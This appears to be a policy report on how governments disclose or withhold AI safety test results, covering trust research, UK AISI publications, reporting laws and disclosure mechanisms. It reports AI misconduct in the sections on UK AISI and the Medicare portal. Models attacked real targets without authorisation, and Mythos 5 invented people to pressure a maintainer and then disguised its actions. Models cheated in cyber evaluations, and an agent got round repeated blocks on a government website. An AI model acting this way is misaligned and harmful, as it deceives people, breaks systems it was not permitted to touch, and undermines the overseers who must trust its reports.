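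For AI, the finding suggests that a statement such as "the NSA's classified tests found no serious risk" could persuade people more than a published report with the same conclusion, even though the public can check only the report. But participants in the experiments could read the documents and judge them, whereas the public will see only a statement that a classified result exists. Having nothing to read may make people trust the statement less, or it may make them trust it more because they can't find faults in the evidence.

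*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examined "quasi-secrecy," in which officials anonymously reveal part of a secret. In two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, such communication could raise support for the use of military force because people inferred that the policy was succeeding. The leaks about the government's AI framework came mostly from people who were complaining about it, but an official could also leak anonymously to reassure the public, and nobody could later hold that official to the statement.

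### How much people mind secrecy

Critics of the American review assume that citizens will resent secrecy. Myrick's *Why So Secretive* (2020) tested how strongly Americans object to secrecy in foreign policy with three survey experiments of 1,000 adults each. Participants read about an invented crisis abroad, such as a dictator torturing his people, in which their government sent either money and weapons or a small military force to help the rebels. Some learned that the government had told the public, and others that it had kept the operation completely secret. They rated their approval from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had worked.

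Secrecy lowered approval by 0.60 points in the first experiment. Once people knew how the operation had turned out, the drop shrank to 0.16, while success raised approval by 1.20. The second experiment gave similar results. In the third, participants read that military experts had agreed that secrecy would make no difference to the outcome, and the government had kept the secret anyway. This lowered approval by 0.89 points at first and by 0.55 after people knew the result.

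Myrick concluded that Americans have only a weak preference for openness and care much more about results. A government that withholds AI findings can therefore expect little public backlash as long as nothing goes wrong. If a hospital network then fails in an attack that officials had foreseen, people would probably judge those officials mainly by the attack rather than the secrecy, and public anger would come too late to affect the decision to withhold the findings.

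People's acceptance of government secrecy depends on the reason for it. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, participants read different justifications for secret talks between governments. They found secrecy more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when a government used it to avoid criticism at home. This suggests that the public would tolerate a secret hacking benchmark more easily than a secret definition of which models the review covers. But participants in these experiments knew the government's true reason. Officials who want to avoid embarrassment do not say so, and if they cite national security for both the benchmark and the definition, citizens cannot tell the reasons apart.

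All of these participants were judging wars and diplomacy, where people are used to secrecy. They may see the safety of a commercial product as more like that of a medicine or a car, for which they expect public test results. Myrick also measured approval of a policy, and a person can approve of secret tests without believing what officials say about them.

### Whether openness raises trust

Campaigners for open government often promise that it will restore trust. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of transparency on trust in government*, tested this promise in the Netherlands and South Korea. They randomly assigned 381 Dutch and 279 Korean students to read government web pages or nothing. The Dutch pages covered a city's air pollution policy and the Korean pages covered national policy on identity theft, because the researchers wanted a subject that people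 in each country cared about.

There were three experiments in each country. One showed students complete information about how officials had reached a decision. Another gave a balanced account of a policy, with its drawbacks. The third reported the policy's results, which were good for some students and bad for others. Afterwards everyone rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty on a five-point scale. The scores for competence changed most:

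| What students read | South Korea: nothing | South Korea: information | Netherlands: nothing | Netherlands: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How officials made the decision | 2.66 | 1.73 | 3.38 | 3.28 |
| The policy, with its drawbacks | 2.37 | 1.97 | 3.22 | 3.02 |
| Good results | 2.93 | 3.23 | 3.15 | 3.23 |
| Bad results | 2.93 | 1.87 | 3.15 | 3.07 |

In South Korea, competence ratings fell by 0.93 after students read about the decision, by 0.40 after the balanced account and by 1.06 after bad results. None of the Dutch changes from the uninformed group was statistically significant. The information did not significantly change ratings of honesty or benevolence in either country. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a government that opened its files to at least seem more honest.

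They attributed the gap between the countries to culture, arguing that South Koreans accept larger inequalities of power and expect more from those in authority, so evidence that the government is fallible disappoints them more. That may be right, but the policies and levels of government also differed, and two countries are too few to separate the effect of culture from that of their other differences.

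The numbers are also less reliable than the totals suggest. The published comparisons cover only 229 Dutch and 151 Korean students, and the Korean group that read about bad results had 17 people. The three Korean groups that read nothing answered the same questions, yet their average ratings ranged from 2.37 to 2.93. That spread of 0.56 is larger than the balanced account's supposed effect of 0.40, which may therefore be mostly noise. The two larger falls are harder to explain as noise.

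*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust* (2022), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier research) by Wang and Guan, combined 436 results from 49 studies and found that transparency raised trust, with an average effect size of 0.13. That is small on any of the usual scales. If it is a correlation, transparency accounts for less than 2% of the variation in trust. If it is a difference in standard deviations, transparency would move an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of trust. The effect was smaller when transparency came through a computer or concerned how officials make decisions.

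The true effect may be smaller still. Ripamonti reviewed the field in a thesis at Bocconi University and found that surveys usually link openness with trust, while experiments give more ambiguous results. Many surveys ask the same people whether the government is open and whether they trust it. Someone who likes the government will tend to answer yes to both, even if its openness did not cause the trust.

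AI testers resemble regulators more than they resemble a city council, and the evidence about regulators is slightly more favourable to disclosure. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies*, worked with the Dutch agencies that supervise financial markets, schools and health care. A representative sample of 1,546 people read about the common dilemma of whether to punish an offender or show leniency. Learning about the decision raised trust in two of the three agencies. Also learning the reasons for it had a clearer effect only for the schools inspectorate. A tester like CAISI makes a similar kind of decision when it judges a model safe enough to release, but its public record is short compared with that of the schools inspectorate.

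A right to information does little by itself to increase trust. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin told some Americans about their rights under the Freedom of Information Act. Those Americans did not trust government agencies more than other participants did, and in some cases trusted them slightly less. A law that lets citizens demand documents may remind them that officials have something to hide.

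Who releases information may matter more than whether the public has a right to it. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders*, a meta-analysis of 75 studies, found that information about public bodies' performance tends to have a stronger effect when it comes from a third party. The analysis covered attitudes and behaviour in general, not trust alone. A test result from an independent laboratory might therefore influence people more than the same result from the agency that made the decision. A damaging report from a third party would presumably have a stronger effect too.

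### Candour about bad news

An agency that honestly discloses a flaw in a popular AI model may drive people away from a product the government wants them to use. Health authorities face the same problem with vaccines. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, using experiments with representative samples of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They preregistered their methods, so they could not pick a flattering analysis after seeing the data.

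One study compared vague messages about a vaccine with specific ones that disclosed either good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance, which an official might use to protect a vaccination campaign, did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories.

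The result is the best available guide to what would happen if an agency announced that a model's safeguards could fail. Fewer people might use the model, but more might believe the agency the next time. The result also suggests that the government was wrong to lift the restrictions on Anthropic's models without a technical explanation. It may not apply fully to AI, for two reasons. People could choose whether to take a vaccine, but they can't choose whether their hospital is attacked, and fear may affect trust differently when people have no choice. Health authorities also publish trial data that independent doctors can check, while outsiders couldn't check an agency's summary of a classified test in the same way.

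In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, worded as either certain or uncertain, and then gave everyone conflicting information. Trust fell more among those who had seen the certain version, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their intention to get vaccinated also fell more, by about the same amount. The sample was small, and the true difference could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

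Conflicting information is almost guaranteed with AI, because thousands of users start looking for weaknesses in a model on the day it comes out. An agency that has called the model safe will have to explain every weakness they find. When UK AISI described its results on the Zero Energy range as a lower bound, it gave itself some protection against being contradicted by the next model or a better attacker.

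Balanced messages seem to do little harm to trust, even among the people they are meant to persuade. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a British trial from April 2021 in which researchers rewrote persuasive vaccine messages to set out the benefits, risks and quality of the evidence. Readers trusted the balanced versions no less than the originals, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted them slightly more. In a similar experiment, Norwegians trusted messages that sounded certain slightly more.

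However, officials may not earn trust by expressing doubt that the evidence does not support. While Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was health secretary, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began telling the public that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out, although the scientific consensus is that there is none. The University of Erfurt, which took part in a study of the change, reported that the new message made Americans less willing to get vaccinated and less trusting of health authorities. According to LISAvienna, the study had 2,989 participants, and its leader, Robert Böhm, said that officials who express uncertainty should explain it in the context of all the research and give clear advice. Officials could mislead people about AI in the same way by emphasising remote doubts about a foreign company's model and leaving out equal doubts about an American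 one. Even if each statement were true, readers would be left with a false comparison.

### What people say they trust

Since 1958 American pollsters have asked, in almost the same words, how much of the time people can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. In the Pew Research Center's survey of September 2025, 17% answered "just about always" or "most of the time", close to the lowest figure on record. Among Republicans it was 26%, and among Democrats 9%. A year earlier, with a Democrat in the White House, Democrats had been the more trusting party by a wide margin. Many people seem to be judging the President when they answer, so changes in this number are weak evidence about any agency's honesty.

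Trust is higher when people are asked about regulating AI. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% did and 32% did not. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Americans were split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not. Republicans were again more trusting than Democrats, 54% to 36%.

The same year, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, found much more agreement among Americans about rules and tests. In their survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Independent experts were the most popular choice to test AI for safety, chosen by 72%, ahead of the government and AI companies.

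These answers do not show that people want agencies to publish what they find. The questions about rules did not mention secrecy or the risk that publishing a test might help an attacker, and support usually falls when a question mentions a drawback. All three surveys also took place before the review of June 2026, so they cannot show how the secret framework has affected public confidence. They do suggest that most Americans would choose something quite different from a classified review led by an intelligence agency.

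The party gap also affects how people interpret silence. A Democrat in 2026 is more likely than a Republican to assume that officials hide alarming results, and so, by the earlier arithmetic, would find the same silence much more worrying. If the White House changes hands, this difference could reverse even if the agency does nothing differently.

### Trust that people ought to lose

Together, the experiments give weak support to the claim that openness raises trust. The effect is positive but small on average, can turn negative when the news is bad, and depends on the agency and the messenger. A secrecy label can make a claim more convincing, so officials who only wanted to be believed might do best by hinting anonymously at impressive classified evidence.

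Defenders of openness can reply that the experiments measure the wrong thing. O'Neill's standard is that people should trust the trustworthy, and average trust cannot show whether they do. Suppose one agency catches nine in ten dangerous models and another catches five in ten, and people who know nothing about either rate their trust in both at 7 out of 10. After the agencies publish their records, people give the better one a 9 and the worse one a 5. An experiment that measured only average trust would find no effect, even though people now know which agency to rely on. If most agencies were like the worse one, openness would lower average trust and still leave people better off.

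In the 1950s, some families who believed the Atomic Energy Commission's assurances about fallout would have given their children powdered milk if they had trusted it less. *Between too much and too little*, a post on the practitioner's blog DemocracySpot, describes the promise that transparency will raise trust as often misleading, because distrust can be warranted. It adds that modern states built their checks and balances on the premise of distrust.

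Korean students who read about good results rated the government's competence at 3.23, and those who read about bad results rated it at 1.87. The difference among Dutch students was in the same direction but much smaller. It is reasonable to think less of an agency when there is evidence that its policy failed. The drop after students read about how officials made the decision is harder to justify, since nothing in the design suggests that the decision was a bad one. Perhaps people expect ordinary government to be more competent than it looks up close.

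The reply also has a weakness: people can lose trust that an agency deserves. The study comparing the Netherlands and South Korea quotes a finding by Kampen and colleagues (2006) that trust "comes on foot and goes away on horseback", meaning that bad experiences do more damage than good ones repair. When UK AISI admitted the flaw in its Zero Energy test, it showed that it checks its own work. But some readers will remember only the mistake, and an agency that never publishes its errors seems to make none.

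The existing experiments can't settle this dispute because they measured how much people trusted an agency, not whether the agency deserved it. None of them used AI test results. A better experiment would use several fictional agencies with different records of catching dangerous models. Some would publish everything, some would announce only good news, and some would say only that their results are secret. Participants would then bet small sums on which models were dangerous. If openness helps, those who saw full records should lose less money, regardless of how much they say they trust the government.

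## What becomes public outside classified review

Much of what the public learned about dangerous AI models in 2026 came from people who did not need the NSA's permission to speak. British testers published results on American models while the American government kept its own results secret. Companies described what their models could do and, in some cases, what the models had done to other people's computers. Two American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report certain dangers, though mostly to officials.

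### What UK AISI publishes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published its own test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the "capture-the-flag" exercises it covers, an attacker has to find data hidden in a vulnerable system. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network on which UK AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

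The institute also published the limits of the test. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack machinery. The model would probably have done better with more computing power. The institute declined to say whether it could break into a well-protected company, because the test networks had no defenders.

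UK AISI names American models when it publishes alone. Its joint report with CAISI on Kimi K3 left them unnamed, probably because the American side preferred that, though neither agency has said so.

In September UK AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. According to The Next Web, the model carried out such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off. The institute also publishes findings that weaken its own results, such as its July report that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

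### What UK AISI keeps back

By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, but its blog has published fewer than a dozen posts about named models since early 2024. Other models appear only as points on a chart, if at all. The 2026 posts that name American models cover computer attacks and unsanctioned behaviour, while those on biology discuss techniques, such as filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data. Readers can learn how well Mythos Preview hacks but not how much it would help someone make a pathogen. This may be a sensible place to draw the line, because developers can fix software flaws after a warning, but people's vulnerability to a pathogen can't be fixed in the same way.

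The public also gets the results late. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated internally that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. It published the February figure in May, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. It published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from TRT Haber, the Prime Minister saw them before the public did. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version and the model on sale had stricter safeguards.

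The Jakarta Post quoted the institute as believing that the Astra models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". This seems to mean that a better-equipped tester could get the models to do more. The institute is not admitting that it is holding back worse results, but outsiders can't rule out that it is.

British information law would not help the public much. UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers it. Anyone can ask for its records, and the department normally has 20 working days to reply. But officials can withhold trade secrets, information that a company supplied in confidence, and anything whose release would harm national security or relations with another state, which could include results that CAISI had shared. For some of these exemptions, they must first weigh the public interest.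 The Act gives absolute protection to information from the security agencies, including GCHQ, the intelligence agency that contains the NCSC, so a request for the NCSC's review of the Zero Energy design would probably fail.

A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, which is much cheaper than suing an American agency. But British citizens have little more right to raw test results than Americans do. UK AISI publishes more, mainly because its leaders and ministers choose to.

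### A test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had been running a hacking challenge on seven models with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters turned off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

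In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

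UK AISI published this account on 4 August, a week after it detected the activity, according to Cyber Daily. The accompanying technical report was 35 pages long, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute admitted several mistakes. Some instructions had wrongly led agents to believe that they could solve the task only by going outside its scope. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people online, and staff had no system for watching the test as it ran. The institute had also been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and in October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

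The institute could hardly have kept the whole episode quiet, because the maintainer had seen the code and GitHub, which hosts the project, had to remove what the agents left behind. But if the institute had said nothing, outsiders would not have known that a government test was the cause or that the testers' choices had contributed. An American agency that ran the same test in a classified setting could have withheld the account on the grounds that it described the agency's methods.

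### Losing and regaining early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that UK AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, that goodwill turned out to depend partly on the US government.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the British until American officials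 had tested them. On 22 September the two companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official saying that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it earlier in September. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or American testers had already finished testing Astra.

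The administration soon dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report on 11 October relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

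UK AISI had lost access to Opus 5.5 and so had nothing to report, which meant the White House did not have to ask it to suppress a report. The institute's blog would have looked much the same in late September if it had tested the model but not yet written up the results. People learned about the lost access from anonymous officials and from de Zoete's letter to a member of Parliament.

### Reporting laws

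California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply.

| Law | Who must report | What they report, and to whom | What the public can see | What stays confidential |
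|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations; the heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Each large developer's safety framework; a report on each new model; from 2027, an annual summary of incidents without names | Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law; developers may redact trade secrets and security details |
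| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Each developer's safety framework; annual reports from a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's public records law exempts trade secrets and information that could endanger people |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, within two to 15 days under the code; a safety report on each model | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | Officials must protect trade secrets and public and national security interests |

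Under all these rules, officials get the detailed account and the public gets a version written by the company. California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that redacts its published documents must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. This description is a little like the list of withheld records that an agency provides in a FOIA lawsuit, except that no citizen can ask a judge to check the developer's account.

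California's duty to report on internal use is the most useful for unreleased models, which the public otherwise hears least about, but the state exempts the summaries filed under it from public disclosure. The state defines a critical safety incident narrowly, covering deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Axios reported that the state laws did not cover what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face.

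The laws do not apply to federal testers. A developer whose model the NSA has judged dangerous must tell Californians about its own assessments, but California cannot make the NSA explain its judgement. SB 53 also lets developers redact information to protect national security, so a company that has signed the government's nondisclosure terms could probably leave out the NSA's judgement.

### What companies say about their own models

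Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. OpenAI disclosed in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a test in which the model built an attack that took over a computer when the computer's browser opened a file. The public can therefore read that OpenAI considers Astra dangerous, but whether the NSA has designated it a covered frontier model is secret.

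System cards can also include findings that governments have not published. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing the companies thought worth listing, or someone may have preferred to leave its findings out.

The main weakness of these documents is that the company chooses the tests, sets the threshold and decides what to include. Admitting danger can also advertise a product's power, and Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who wondered whether developers had disclosed recent incidents partly for that reason. Outside evaluators provide some check on companies' claims. Irregular found that Astra's average success rate on a suite of complete attack scenarios was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports OpenAI's claim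 of a large advance. But Astra solved none of Irregular's "Elite" challenges.

In September, six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that includes an outside auditor for each company. Agreeing to hire an auditor does not commit a company to publishing the findings, and auditors normally report to the client that pays them. Investors can read an auditor's opinion on a public company's accounts because securities law requires the company to file it, but no such law backs the accord. If federal agencies collected the audits, the companies would probably claim FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information.

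California's law may make some of this public, since it requires large developers to state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. The public will therefore probably learn that an audit took place and read the company's summary of it, which is less than UK AISI publishes about its own tests.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The dates are unusually well documented because in November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct much of what happened:

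| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
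| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| By 24 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary committee | 109 |
| 23 November | The government releases the messages | 157 |

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute, then turned to the Medicare portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the system blocked the agent several times before the agent found a way around, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian article based on Reuters' reporting. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

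OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. It waited about four weeks before emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing in Sydney that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff had treated it as a technical matter and so contacted technical people instead of ministers.

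The government was responsible for the last two weeks of the delay. Its security staff took five days to find the email and confirm the flaw, and about four more days passed before the Prime Minister's office heard. The messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Officials can reasonably want to fix a website's flaw before disclosing it, but they also had an interest in announcing the breach first.

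The public learned a good deal soon after the announcement. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported officials' account on 24 September, and OpenAI apologised within days (SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026)). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Kwon promised immediate notice in future and a review of agents' tests going back to November 2025. OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

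This began with a voluntary email. The American framework reportedly has no process for public incident reporting, and California's definition of an incident would probably not have covered a breach that injured nobody and posed no risk of catastrophe. The EU rules apply to models on the European market, and this model was unreleased. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering.

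A reporting law would still depend on companies to find their own incidents. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of its records. Neither Services Australia nor any other victim could have done that search, because only OpenAI had the logs.

### What a government report would add

Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model from the account of the classification rules, put it on sale after the three-week delay officials had requested. The developer would publish a system card, and if UK AISI had early access, it might publish a result from one of its own simulated networks a few weeks later. An electricity company could learn from these that Larch can break into networks like its own, which is most of what it needs to know. It probably wouldn't learn that American officials had thought the model dangerous enough to delay, or that two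 of their testers had thought the test too short.

Other channels already replace much of what CAISI no longer publishes about computer attacks. The Zero Energy results are more detailed than anything CAISI has released about a named American model since 2024. But these channels are only a partial replacement, because Washington can interrupt British access, as it did in September, and companies decide what goes into their system cards.

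Much less becomes public about the risks of AI helping with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. UK AISI publishes few results in these fields about particular models. Companies also lack much of the classified knowledge needed to judge whether an answer is dangerous, which is why Anthropic needed the NNSA's help with its nuclear classifier. The government may be the only tester able to say whether a model would help an attacker, so the public loses more when the government withholds its findings on these risks.

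Outside testers also can't show how good the American tests are. If UK AISI finds a model dangerous, the public doesn't learn whether the NSA had found the same thing months earlier or missed it. To judge the tests, the public would need the NSA's record of which models it tested, what it concluded and how often it turned out to be wrong.

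## Mechanisms that could make oversight more open

The NSA could publish much of that record without revealing its test tasks, because most of it consists of counts. American intelligence agencies already publish counts about their surveillance, which is at least as sensitive. Governments have also tried boards of investigators, rules that presume disclosure, and legal protection for insiders. Cryptographers have a method that would keep an agency from changing a secret report without being noticed. How useful each of these would be for AI depends partly on whether a president could end it and whether anyone outside the government would notice.

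### Counts and two-part reports

In June 2014, a year after Snowden's leaks, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) began releasing yearly figures on surveillance, although no law required it. Congress made some of the figures mandatory in 2015 and expanded the requirement in later laws. The thirteenth edition of ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts 349,823 foreigners targeted under Section 702 in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. The FBI searched the collected data with 7,413 terms associated with Americans, up from 5,518. The NSA revealed 24,487 American identities to agencies that had asked for them, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributed the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure.

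The surveillance figures that ODNI publishes reveal no targets or methods, yet critics have used them. The 2022 edition, which counted searches differently from later editions, showed that the FBI had made up to 3.4 million searches for information on Americans in a year. Opponents of the surveillance programme often cited that number before Congress tightened the FBI's rules in 2024. The agencies do their own counting, which is a weakness, although ODNI explains the method at length and corrects earlier editions.

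The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, so he has a precedent in his own office. An annual report on AI testing could include these counts:

| Count for the year | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| Models offered for review, and models tested | Whether official silence about a model is likely to mean that nobody tested it |
| Models above the threshold | How often the tests find a danger |
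| Delays and changes that officials requested | Whether the review affects what companies release |
| Reviews that ended before testers had finished | Whether 30 days is long enough |
| Assessments written, published and withheld, with reasons | How readily the agency publishes alarming and reassuring results |
| Models that officials cleared and later restricted | How often the tests missed something |

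With these counts, citizens could interpret an agency's silence from its record instead of guessing at its habits.

Counts of AI models could be small enough to reveal which models they refer to, a problem that surveillance figures mostly avoid. If the NSA reported one model above its threshold in a year when two companies had released strong models, many people would guess which one it was. The agency could publish ranges, as American companies already do for the surveillance orders they receive, or combine several years. But a range of "0 to 9" would hide almost everything if the government reviewed only a dozen models, and combining years would delay disclosure.

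The public can't learn from counts what a particular model can do. To disclose that, an agency could write each assessment in two parts, with the conclusions in a public document and the attack methods in a classified annex. The Obama administration's rules on classification already make this the preferred arrangement when only a small portion of a document is secret, and intelligence chiefs give Congress a public assessment of foreign threats alongside a classified one.

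In a two-part report, officials could move awkward material into the classified annex. In October 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that drew on a classified estimate. The Senate intelligence committee later found that the public paper lacked many of the estimate's caveats and some of its dissenting views. For example, Air Force analysts had doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons, but the public paper left this out. An inspector general with access to both parts could certify that the public part gives a fair account of the whole, including any dissent. Without such a check, a two-part report on AI could mislead people more than silence would, because it would look complete.

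A president can end voluntary publication at once, as the White House did with CAISI's assessments. Ending a report required by statute takes an act of Congress, but officials can also fail to produce it, as they have with the figures on software flaws.

### A presumption of disclosure

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about. When an agency discovers one, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report it for repair or keep it for hacking. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the agency sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other members of the review board. They have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If they can't agree, they vote, and if the decision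 is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. The board reconsiders a flaw it has kept secret every year, or within one business day of the government learning that criminals or foreign governments are using it.

The members include the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. The charter published in 2017 also lists the Treasury and Commerce. It directs members to consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations. They also consider the harm to American companies and foreign relations if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. Members should favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding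 interest" in keeping the flaw secret.

Agencies can withhold from the board flaws they bought under a nondisclosure agreement or received from a foreign government on similar terms, but they must tell the board's other members how many they withheld.

The government set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and kept its existence secret until 2014. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that in the early years only the NSA was reviewing software flaws, and not in the way the charter required. Because the process was secret, nobody outside the government could complain that agencies were ignoring it. A lawsuit made the charter public in 2016, and the 2017 revision gave more weight to the public's interest.

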